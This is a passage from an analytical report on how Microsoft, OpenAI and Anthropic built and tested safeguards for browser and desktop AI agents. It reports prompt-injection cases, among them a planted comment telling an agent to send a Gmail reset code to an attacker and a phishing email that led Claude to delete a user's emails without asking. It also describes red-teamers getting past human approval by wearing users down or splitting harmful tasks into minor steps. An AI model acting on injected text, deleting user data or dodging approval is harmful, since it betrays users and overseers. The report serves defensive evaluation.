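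Edge asked for permission when the agent reached a sensitive page, such as email, banking or health. A second model also checked whether the agent had strayed from its task. In Microsoft's example, the agent opens Wikipedia, and the user sees a message that the site "might not be related to this action" and can continue or cancel. Edge left that decision to the user, whereas the User Alignment Critic that Google described for Chrome six weeks later can veto an action itself. Users might find it hard to tell whether a visit to Wikipedia was a useful detour or the first sign of an attack.

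Microsoft's examples for Edge do not include a prompt before a purchase. If the agent ordered the wrong item from an approved shop, checks on the site and its relevance might not catch the mistake.

Other protections worked even if a person or a model made the wrong decision. The browser prevented the agent from filling in saved passwords, downloading files, starting other programs or granting a site access to the camera. These limits follow the taxonomy's advice to isolate the agent from anything it doesn't need. They also rule out some useful work, such as downloading a bill or logging in with a saved password.

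Microsoft was still testing two defences from its researchers. Spotlighting separates the user's instructions more clearly from the text of web pages, to help the model ignore commands in that text. Task Tracker monitors changes in the model's internal activity after it reads outside data, to detect drift from the user's request. Microsoft promised to report how well both worked. By 2026 it was offering its Browse with Copilot feature to paying consumers in the United States, who could interrupt the agent or take control at any time.

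### Agents in Windows

On 16 October 2025, Microsoft announced that Copilot Actions would also work with files and programs on Windows 11 computers. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) sets out four principles that agents must meet to use the new features:

- An agent has its own account, separate from the user's.
- It starts with few permissions and gets access only to what the user explicitly allows.
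- A trusted source must sign it, so that Windows can block it if it misbehaves.
- It collects and processes data only for clearly defined purposes.

The separate account was the part of this plan that most clearly reached the product. Windows Insider testers began receiving the feature in November. The agent worked on its own desktop, in a separate Windows session, while they kept using the computer. If someone tried to shut down the machine, Windows could warn that "someone else" was still using it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes this setup as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, while still isolating the agent.

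File access was controlled less strictly than the second principle suggests. Turning on the feature let agents read and change files in six folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures, where many people keep most of their personal files. Only an administrator could turn it on, but the setting then applied to everyone who used the computer, so one family member could enable it for the others without their explicit permission.

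Microsoft tightened this in December. Newer test versions of Windows asked for consent when an agent tried to use the six folders, and users could choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. This was a clear improvement and one of the few cases of a company adding a confirmation step after launch. It still fell short of another Microsoft principle, that permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound", because the choice covered all six folders together and "Allow Always" had no end date.

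Microsoft's rules on user approval of agent actions were inconsistent. It wrote in its security goals that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". In announcing Copilot Actions, it said only that the agent "may request" approval when a task involved sensitive actions or important decisions. Applying the first rule to every click would require far too many prompts. The second rule leaves open which actions are sensitive and whether the agent will ask.

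Approving a plan could be a compromise between the two. Under Microsoft's principles, users should be able to review an agent's steps, approve them all at once and then monitor the work. There should also be a log that reveals any tampering. Microsoft said users could watch Copilot Actions and take over at any time, but it did not describe a plan-approval screen or such a log among the preview's controls.

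Microsoft warned that prompt injection could lead an agent to steal data or install malware, and urged people to understand the security implications before turning on the agentic feature. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* interpreted this as a warning that the risks could outweigh the gains without proper controls.

Cunningham (2025), in *Microsoft tries to head off the “novel security risks” of Windows 11*, wrote that AI features were working their way "deeper into the bedrock of the operating system". Windows Latest (2025) pointed out that the limits on file access should keep agents out of system directories and stored credentials. Microsoft also reduced the risk in 2025 by keeping the feature off by default and limiting it to volunteer testers, but that protection would end if it later turned the agents on for ordinary customers.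 In June 2026, Microsoft described containment, identity and manageability as part of the foundation of Windows, so it evidently expected agents to stay.

### Human approval after a year of attacks

Microsoft's AI Red Team updated its taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of testing agents already in use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that, of all the failures studied, testers were most consistently able to bypass human approval. Some testers wore users down with requests. Others split a harmful task into steps that each seemed too minor to review, or took advantage of systems in which a model decided whether to ask for approval. In several tests, an outside attack led to serious harm, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent.

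Microsoft did not give success rates or name the systems, so these results can't be attributed to Copilot. But human review of computer use in Copilot Studio depended on a model to request it, one of the weaknesses the testers exploited. Microsoft had warned customers about this weakness, and the tests suggest the warning was justified.

The updated guidance recommends that fixed rules decide when an agent must ask for approval, with stricter requirements for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage. The request should describe what the agent's tools are about to do, based on the tool calls themselves, not the agent's account of them. That would fix the 2025 example in which the user approved an email without knowing its contents or recipients. Microsoft also recommends watching for unusual numbers of requests, which may mean an attacker is trying to tire the user out.

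In September 2026, Microsoft's product roadmap listed a Copilot Studio setting that would implement part of this advice as in development, with release planned for that month. The setting lets a maker require approval for a particular tool, such as one that sends email or processes payments, regardless of the agent's instructions. The maker has to turn it on for each tool. The approval request appears in the channel where the agent is deployed, such as Microsoft Teams, and the person asked can approve the action once, approve it for the rest of the session or refuse it. Someone has to be available to answer, even if an event starts the agent at night.

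## OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Atlas browser, 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which brought Operator's abilities into ChatGPT and combined them with deep research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web at length and writing reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests, among other tasks, planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients, which is similar to the cheesecake errand that went wrong in the 2023 white paper.

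Operator had worked only through a browser. ChatGPT agent could also run code in a terminal and use connectors to look things up in the user's Gmail, GitHub and other accounts without opening a web page. It was also available to far more people. Operator had required the $200-a-month Pro plan, but subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could make 40 ChatGPT agent requests a month. OpenAI added Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August.

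OpenAI acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than before, even with extra safeguards. In one example it gave users, someone asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. While searching, the agent comes across a planted comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to a malicious website.

### What OpenAI kept, added and might revisit

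OpenAI kept Operator's main safeguards. The agent asked for confirmation before purchases and emails, gave the user control of the browser to enter passwords, and was trained to refuse tasks such as bank transfers. It could not open sites on a blocklist, and automated monitors still scanned for prompt injections.

Watch mode also remained. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it switched on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. It applied only to the visual browser, so the agent could apparently read the same inbox through a connector while the user was away. But connectors were read-only, so the agent had to use the website to send an email, and the user had to log in there first.

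OpenAI added two limits at launch:

- The terminal could use the internet only to download images and certain datasets, such as official government data. Without this limit, a hijacked agent could have used a line of code to send the user's files to an attacker.
- ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next, was off, so a prompt injection could not extract anything from it.

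OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the memory ban. It did not say this about confirmation prompts, but it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required, to make the agent more useful.

There is no public sign that OpenAI lifted any of the three limits while it offered ChatGPT agent. The agent's release notes have only two entries, the launch and the August expansion, and its help page still listed watch mode after the product closed. The MIT AI Agent Index lists access to chat history and stored memories, but also notes that memory was off at launch. The listed access may describe ChatGPT in general rather than the agent specifically.

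Users could follow the agent's work through on-screen narration and interrupt it at any point. But OpenAI's compliance logs for businesses included only conversations with the agent, not individual actions such as its use of the virtual computer or its requests to apps. A company investigating a mistake therefore lacked the ledger of the agent's actions that the white paper had called particularly important.

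### How the agent scored against Operator

In the system card, OpenAI compares the agent with both the GPT-4o and the o3 version of Operator. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
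| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted active data theft | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The o3 column gives the results for the version of Operator that users already had. The new agent did better than that version on one test and worse on four. OpenAI does not report the number of cases in these tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

OpenAI says the agent's confirmation recall of 91.0% is an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were "false negatives", presumably cases that the test marked as failures although the agent had behaved correctly. OpenAI does not give the fraction, but if it were half, the true recall would be 95.5%.

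The Operator scores here are also slightly lower than the 92% and 94% in OpenAI's earlier reports. The scores differ about as much between reports as between products, so the agent probably asked about as often as Operator had.

The agent did much better on critical actions, asking for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and changes to editing permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These results matter more than the average because a missed prompt before a payment can do more harm than one before a minor edit. As with Operator, OpenAI did not report how often the agent asked unnecessarily.

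OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that made this mistake a quarter of the time would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

The financial test measures whether the agent refuses user requests such as account transfers. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of these tasks, compared with 2% for the o3 version of Operator, and OpenAI does not explain the drop in refusals. This is less alarming than an unrequested payment, because the user had asked for the transfer and a confirmation prompt should still have appeared before any money moved. But the launch post says ChatGPT was trained to refuse bank transfers, and someone reading that would not have expected a failure rate this high.

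The last three rows show resistance to prompt injection in scenarios based on OpenAI's red-teaming. In the simplest, the agent must ignore irrelevant instructions on a page. In the next, the attacker tries to get information that is already in the conversation. In the third, active data theft, the attacker wants information that the agent would first have to fetch, for instance by opening the user's email. The new agent resisted 67% of active data theft attacks, down from 75% for the o3 version. The decline was especially concerning because connectors had just given the agent access to more data.

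Scores also depend heavily on where the attacks come from. On artificially generated examples for the text browser, the agent ignored 99.5% of the malicious or irrelevant instructions.

All these injection scores are for the model alone. To steal data from a real user, an attack would also have to get past the monitors and filters, and often a confirmation prompt or watch mode. It could not use ChatGPT's memory or open an unrestricted connection from the terminal. The attack success rate against the whole product should therefore have been well below 33%. If the other layers had stopped nine in ten of the attacks that worked on the model, about 3% of all attacks would have succeeded.

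But the nine in ten figure is only an assumption. OpenAI published no figure for the whole system, and this time it also left out its monitors' recall and false alarm rates, which it had published for Operator. It withheld details of specific attacks to avoid giving attackers a roadmap, which is a good reason to keep the attacks secret but hardly a reason to withhold a percentage.

### Signed web requests

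ChatGPT agent made some progress on attributability, the white paper's practice of letting outsiders find out who is behind an agent. Browsers and bots normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text that anyone can copy. The MIT AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT agent's line could look like that of an ordinary Chrome browser, so websites had to rely on a cryptographic signature to recognize the agent.

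OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same signing standard as used by the agent's successor. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key on ChatGPT's website.
2. Each request from the agent carries a signature made with the private key, a line describing what the signature covers, and a line naming ChatGPT as the sender.
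3. The website, or a security company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT. An impostor can copy the name but cannot sign a new request without the private key. This meets the white paper's requirement for a credential that is hard to fake.

Shavit and colleagues also wanted the credential to identify the accountable user, but the signature identifies only the product. If someone used the agent to defraud a shop, the shop could show that the orders came through ChatGPT but would need OpenAI's help to identify the user. OpenAI's instructions for websites do not include a way to request this help.

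This is probably the right compromise for most browsing, since a person who sends an agent to read the news should not have to give every site their name. The gap matters more for high-stakes transactions, such as banking. OpenAI presents the signatures mainly as a way for websites to let its agent through their security filters, which does not require knowing who the user is.

### Atlas and the user's own logins

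On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a Mac web browser with ChatGPT built in. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Business plans could try a preview of its agent mode. ChatGPT agent had used a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, where users had to log in to each site they wanted it to use. In Atlas, the agent clicked and typed in the user's own browser, where they might already be logged in to their email, bank and work accounts.

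According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps and files on the computer. It also could not use saved passwords, autofill data or ChatGPT's memories, according to the launch documentation that Willison quoted. The Atlas agent had fewer tools than ChatGPT agent but could start with access to many more accounts.

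Users could reduce that access with logged-out mode. In this mode, the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies (the small files that keep people signed in) and could not enter an account without specific approval. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports that users could make this choice site by site.

Logged-out mode was probably the best protection in Atlas because it did not depend on the model's judgement. A malicious page, however persuasive, can't make an agent leak emails from an account the agent can't open. But users had to choose the mode, and many of the tasks OpenAI advertised, such as reading a team's past documents or having groceries delivered, work badly without logins.

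Atlas's agent also paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI had mentioned email as well for Operator and ChatGPT agent, but it has not disclosed whether the rule in Atlas covered email.

A test attack made the Atlas agent email the user's resignation, which showed that email was a danger. The agent was supposed to ask before sending an email, but OpenAI's account of the attack does not mention a confirmation prompt or a pause.

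The memory rule had at least one exception by 2026. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that if the user had turned on "browser memories", details that ChatGPT saved from sites the user visited, agent mode could use them. OpenAI may have allowed this from the start, since these were separate from the ChatGPT memories that were off limits at launch. A hijacked agent might therefore be able to reveal something about the user's browsing history.

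In a notice in agent mode, OpenAI warned that "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards".

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Security researchers soon confirmed the warning. Fortune (2025) reports that several manipulated the Atlas agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. Brave, which makes a competing browser, published research warning that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

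OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that its safeguards would not stop every attack. On 22 December, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hoped instead to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive.

OpenAI trained an AI model to attack the agent. The model writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns everything the agent would think and do in response. The model then revises the instruction and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. Some of the resulting attacks unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that human testers had not found.

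OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the successful attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. But OpenAI did not publish the attack success rate before or after the update, so it's unclear how much safer Atlas became.

The comparison with scams is reasonable, but people vary in what they fall for, while Atlas users all relied on much the same agent. An attack that worked on one user's agent would probably work on many others. However, OpenAI could protect all users at once by updating the agent, and there is no equivalent way to protect people from scams.

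OpenAI also advised users to choose logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account, read confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions. Its example of a prompt to avoid was "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." The advice is sound, but people would like to give agents this kind of chore.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to make unauthorized transactions. For people who want more certainty, OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it opened to all logged-in users in June 2026. The setting restricts live web browsing and agent mode to prevent data theft, so users lose much of what the agent can do.

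### ChatGPT Work and its default approval rule

Neither product lasted long. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project and use the customer's apps and files and a cloud browser. The same day, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its release. OpenAI has also withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs its users to ChatGPT Work.

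At first, the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or make payments. These limits removed much of the risk but also much of the browser's usefulness. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but got stuck at the login, and asked OpenAI to bring agent mode back.

OpenAI added logins for Plus and Pro subscribers on 25 August. Users enter their password in a secure form that the agent's model cannot see, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The agent can stay signed in for later tasks.

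The default approval rule depends on whether the agent is using a website or a connected app. The table combines OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* with OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*:

| What the agent wants to do | Default |
|---|---|
| Open a new website in the cloud browser | Asks the user |
| Make a booking, payment or other commitment on a website | Asks the user, even if they have approved the site |
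| Take a low-risk action in a connected app | Goes ahead |
| Take a higher-risk action in a connected app | May ask the user or refuse |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and making a purchase.

Users can loosen these defaults. They can let ChatGPT check the addresses of new websites and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that consequential actions needed separate confirmation under every setting. For some connected apps, however, users can allow all supported actions without further prompts. In the desktop app, they can have a model review the agent's requests for extra access. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses this kind of automated approval.

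In September 2026, OpenAI relaxed the default for new connections to health data. They now follow the user's general setting for apps, which allows low-risk actions unless the user has changed it. ChatGPT can therefore use connected health data when relevant without asking each time, but it still has to ask before emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen not to be asked each time. That figure shows that the prompts were unpopular, but not whether people had judged the risk to be low or were tired of answering them.

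The three limits that OpenAI had said it might revisit in July 2025 have largely disappeared in the newer products:

- **Watch mode:** OpenAI does not mention it in its current guide to the cloud browser. Users can close their computer while the agent works, and since 25 August 2026 this has included work on some signed-in sites.
- **Terminal restrictions:** In the desktop app, the agent asks by default before using the internet. If the user turns on full access, OpenAI lets it run commands with a network connection and no approval.
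- **Memory:** OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, have a memory that they keep when the user contacts them by text message.

OpenAI did not announce any of these changes as the end of an earlier safeguard. The clearest divergence is that, judging by its documentation, OpenAI has withdrawn watch mode from its main consumer agent. The agent still has to ask before making a payment, but the user may no longer be there to notice if it misreads a page in their account. Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, are meant to keep working between conversations, so they will usually be unsupervised.

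## Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, August 2025

In 2024, Anthropic left most computer-use safeguards to developers. In August 2025, it began testing its own browser agent, Claude for Chrome, so it was now both developing the model and deploying the system. It published its first general framework for safe agents the same month, so its guidance can be compared directly with its product.

### Five principles

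Anthropic says that it aims to follow five principles when it develops agents:

- Humans stay in control while the agent works on its own.
- People can see what the agent is doing and why.
- The agent acts in line with human values and with what its users expect.
- The agent does not carry private information from one task into another where it doesn't belong.
- The developer secures the agent against attacks, including prompt injection.

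Under the first principle, humans should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". In Anthropic's example, an agent that manages expenses finds that a company spends too much on software. The company "would likely want" a human to approve before the agent cancels any subscriptions. Anthropic doesn't define a high-stakes decision or list actions that always need approval, though Google's security guidance from May 2025 had named some.

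The framework also describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, applies the principle. By default, Claude can read files without asking but needs approval before changing anything, and users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. This rule is hard to apply in a browser, where even reading a page exposes the agent to prompt injection and, as with Mariner, safe clicks are hard to tell from risky ones.

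The third principle resembles the surprise rule that Gabriel and colleagues had proposed at Google. Anthropic's example is an agent that, when asked to "organize my files," deletes apparent duplicates and rearranges all the folders. Unlike OpenAI's white paper, the framework does not recommend time-outs or a way to trace an agent to the person behind it.

### A pilot for 1,000 subscribers

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic offered a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The plan cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). The extension could see the user's page, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that its staff had used early versions to schedule meetings, draft emails and handle routine expense reports. The company wanted testers who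 were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

The pilot had three main controls:

- Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to each website.
- Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions, such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data.
- Anthropic blocked some categories of website altogether, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.

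Users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for permission less often. Claude kept "certain safeguards" for highly sensitive actions, but Anthropic did not specify them.

These controls fit the framework's first principle fairly well, and the confirmation rule is more concrete than anything in the framework. Oddly, Anthropic's examples of actions that needed confirmation don't include deletion, even though its own example of an agent going too far was one that deleted files.

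Anthropic also told testers to start with trusted sites and to avoid sites with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. A tester who followed this advice strictly could hardly have used Claude with their email, since most inboxes contain information of each kind.

### Two attack tests

Anthropic tested the extension with 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them, equivalent to 29 and about 14 of the 123 cases.

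In one successful attack, Claude was going through a user's inbox and found a message that seemed to come from the user's employer. The message asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the emails without asking the user. With the new safeguards, it recognized the message as a likely phishing attempt and did not act on it.

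Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, so the 11.2% applies to the product when it shows few confirmation prompts. In the standard mode, users could have stopped some of the remaining attacks. Anthropic did not measure how many they would have stopped, and a prompt might not have appeared for an action like deleting email.

A second test covered four types of browser-specific attack, including instructions hidden in form fields invisible to human visitors, in URL text and in tab titles. In this test, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

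The result was better mainly because Anthropic had built mitigations for these four types of attack, while the larger test covered many more. The four types were probably also easier to stop. A command in an invisible form field is suspicious because of where it is, whatever it says. The "mailbox hygiene" email, however, was in the inbox the user had asked Claude to read and looked much like a real message from an IT department, so Claude had to judge whether the request made sense in order to reject it.

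Anthropic did not publish the number of cases in the second test. A rate of 35.7% would match 5 successes in 14, so the set may have been quite small. The 0% result shows only that Anthropic had blocked the versions it tried of four known attacks, and other browser-specific attacks might still have worked.

### "Catastrophic failure rate"

Two days before the launch, Simon Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2025) then argued that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

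Security engineers have good reason to be this strict, because an attacker can keep trying. If ten different attacks on the same user each had an independent 11.2% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. But the 11.2% applies only when an attack reaches the agent. Most web pages contain no attacks, so the share of ordinary tasks that went wrong this way would have been far lower.

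Willison also thought it unreasonable to expect users to make good decisions about these risks, which both the site permissions and the autonomous mode required them to do. He still credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the dangers, and called its approach the most "open-eyed" he had seen.

Anthropic addressed this kind of objection in its announcement. It agreed that the extension was not ready for general use and wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" first. But it argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make, so it needed a small group of real users to find out which protections worked. It said it would widen access gradually as it developed stronger safeguards.

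A limited release reduces the total harm, and attackers have little reason to design attacks for a product with 1,000 users. But each of those users faced the same 11.2% attack success rate as a member of the public would have. Limiting the release is reasonable only if testers understand the risk and Anthropic waits for better safeguards before giving more people access.

### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

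According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, which use the product's later name, the company expanded the pilot to 10,000 users on 16 September, three weeks after the launch, and admitted everyone still on the waitlist on 29 September. The notes for those dates list new features but no new defences against attacks. One feature let Claude keep working while the user was in another tab, as long as Chrome stayed open. This made Claude more convenient but harder to supervise, a trade-off Google had also made when it dropped Mariner's active-tab rule.

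The next expansion fits the promise better. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers as a beta and published new test results. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Launch safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
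| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The November safeguards greatly reduced the attack success rate for every model. They consisted mainly of better classifiers and a better way of steering the model after a classifier detected a possible attack. The launch safeguards had more than halved the rate in the August test, but in this one they reduced it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4 and hardly at all for Opus 4.5.

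Some attacks may also have been wrongly recorded as successes. Anthropic had another model, Haiku 4.5, judge whether each attack had worked, and found that the model sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never missed a real one. Even so, Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

On the same day, Anthropic reduced the number of confirmation prompts. Users could now approve a plan and let Claude carry it out without asking again. They could also schedule tasks, which might run when nobody was at the computer to answer a prompt. On 18 December, Anthropic opened the beta to every paid plan. Company administrators could turn the extension off or restrict it to approved sites.

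### Automated approval becomes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the general release on all paid plans. The main change was automated approval. A classifier now checks each action before Claude takes it and blocks any that don't match the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode uses the same mechanism. Other detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan web content for prompt injections before Claude acts on it.

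Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* confirms that the side panel, where users give Claude its tasks, starts in this mode. If they choose another, it keeps their choice. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

| Mode | Who checks Claude's actions |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user approves a plan, and Claude asks again before leaving it or doing something sensitive |
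| Automatically approve (default) | A classifier checks every action, and Claude sometimes asks the user |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody, apart from a few actions that always need permission |

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking for permission at each step. Anthropic has made monitoring the default, even though this mode uses up more of a subscriber's usage limit than the other two. Users also give up some privacy, as the white paper had warned. The classifier can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that the company can keep a copy.

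Automated approval also changed which actions a person confirms. In 2025, Anthropic's examples of such actions were publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, from shortly before the general release, says that Claude still asks before making a purchase or sharing personal data, but publishing is no longer among the examples. When Claude is about to submit a form or send a message, the classifier reviews the action instead. This seems to weaken the confirmation prompt, though the classifier may catch more attacks than a user who has stopped reading the prompts.

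The permissions guide lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take in any mode, which contradicts the statement on another page that Claude asks first. A user who reads both pages cannot tell whether Claude can buy something for them. The guide also prohibits permanent deletion, including of emails. If Claude follows that rule, it fixes the vulnerability that the "mailbox hygiene" attack exposed.

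Anthropic blocked financial sites in the pilot, but Claude can now open them with the user's permission. Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. It also holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages.

### A harder test

By the general release, the older test no longer distinguished between models. None of its attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and the classifier, so Anthropic retired the test.

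Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the replacement. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic chose 129 environments in which the agent always sees them. It makes ten attempts in each. A program inside the environment, and not another model, checks whether the attack worked. These are the results for models that reason before acting:

| Model | Without safeguards | With probes and classifier |
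|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

In its release announcement, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.3% for Fable 5 with full safeguards. It checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

The rates of 11.2% in August 2025, 1.4% in November and 0% a year after the launch aren't directly comparable, because they come from tests with different attacks, numbers of attempts and ways of judging success. Only one configuration gives a rough idea of how much harder the newest test is. Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards had a rate of 1.4% on that month's test and 16.7% on the new one. Anthropic had also changed some settings, such as how long the model reasoned, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference.

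A fair comparison uses only the new test, where the figure fell from 16.7% with the best protection of November 2025 to between 0% and 0.3% for the newest models in August 2026. This is a larger improvement than the older figures suggest.

The results also show that safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model itself. On its own, Mythos 5 followed nearly 30% of the attacks, about thirty times the rate for Sonnet 5. With the probes and classifier, both rates were zero. Anyone who chooses "Skip all approvals" loses the classifier, so their safety depends much more on which model they use.

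The scenario counts are also relevant to Willison's objection. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If the ten attempts in each environment had been independent, about 31% of the environments would have had at least one success. The actual share was 11 of 129, or 9%. Successful attacks were concentrated in a few environments, so repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if the attempts had been independent.

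Even with no successful attacks in 129 environments, the true share of similar environments where an attack could work might be as high as 2%, and the test cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic tells users that the risk "is not zero". The product still fails Willison's original standard of completely reliable protection, although attacks stopped succeeding at the rate he called catastrophic long ago. Users have also moved to newer models, since Anthropic's *Release notes* list Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 alone.

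### Approving the plan instead of the steps

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026), published between the beta and the general release, returns to the five principles and explains how the company applies three of them. Its discussion of human control begins with permissions for each kind of action. For example, a user might always let Claude read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

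Anthropic acknowledges that asking users to approve each action works poorly for tasks with dozens of actions, because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. It addresses this with Plan Mode in Claude Code, where Claude shows everything it intends to do and the user can edit the plan before approving it as a whole. The user can still interrupt later. In Anthropic's experience, users most want to exercise their judgement on the overall strategy.

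This is a sensible reading of the 2025 principle, which never required approval of every step. A person can review one plan more carefully than forty separate clicks. In the example of the overspending company, the plan would list the subscriptions to cancel, and the manager could strike one out.

Plans are less useful against prompt injection. The user approves the plan before the agent reads the pages it will visit, so the agent encounters any malicious text after approval. The plan then helps only if something makes the agent follow it. The extension's plans name the sites Claude may use, and Claude is supposed to ask before going elsewhere. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of the December 2025 beta, warned that these approvals could become tiring too, and showed Claude visiting Wikipedia, which the approved plan had not mentioned.

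An agent also has to notice when its plan no longer covers the situation. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous tasks and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This suggests that Claude responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments.

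Anthropic wrote in the same post that its defences were "not a guarantee" and that the industry had no rigorous, standardized way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. Three months later, it reported results on a shared benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, so it compares the models more than the browser products built on them.

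In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, users approve a plan before Claude carries it out. Anthropic's permissions guide describes no such step for automatic approval, the default since August 2026. Subscribers who never change the setting therefore approve neither the plan nor each step. Claude interrupts them only when the classifier stops an action or when it reaches one of the few actions that still need a person's permission.

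## Claude Code and whether approval prompts work

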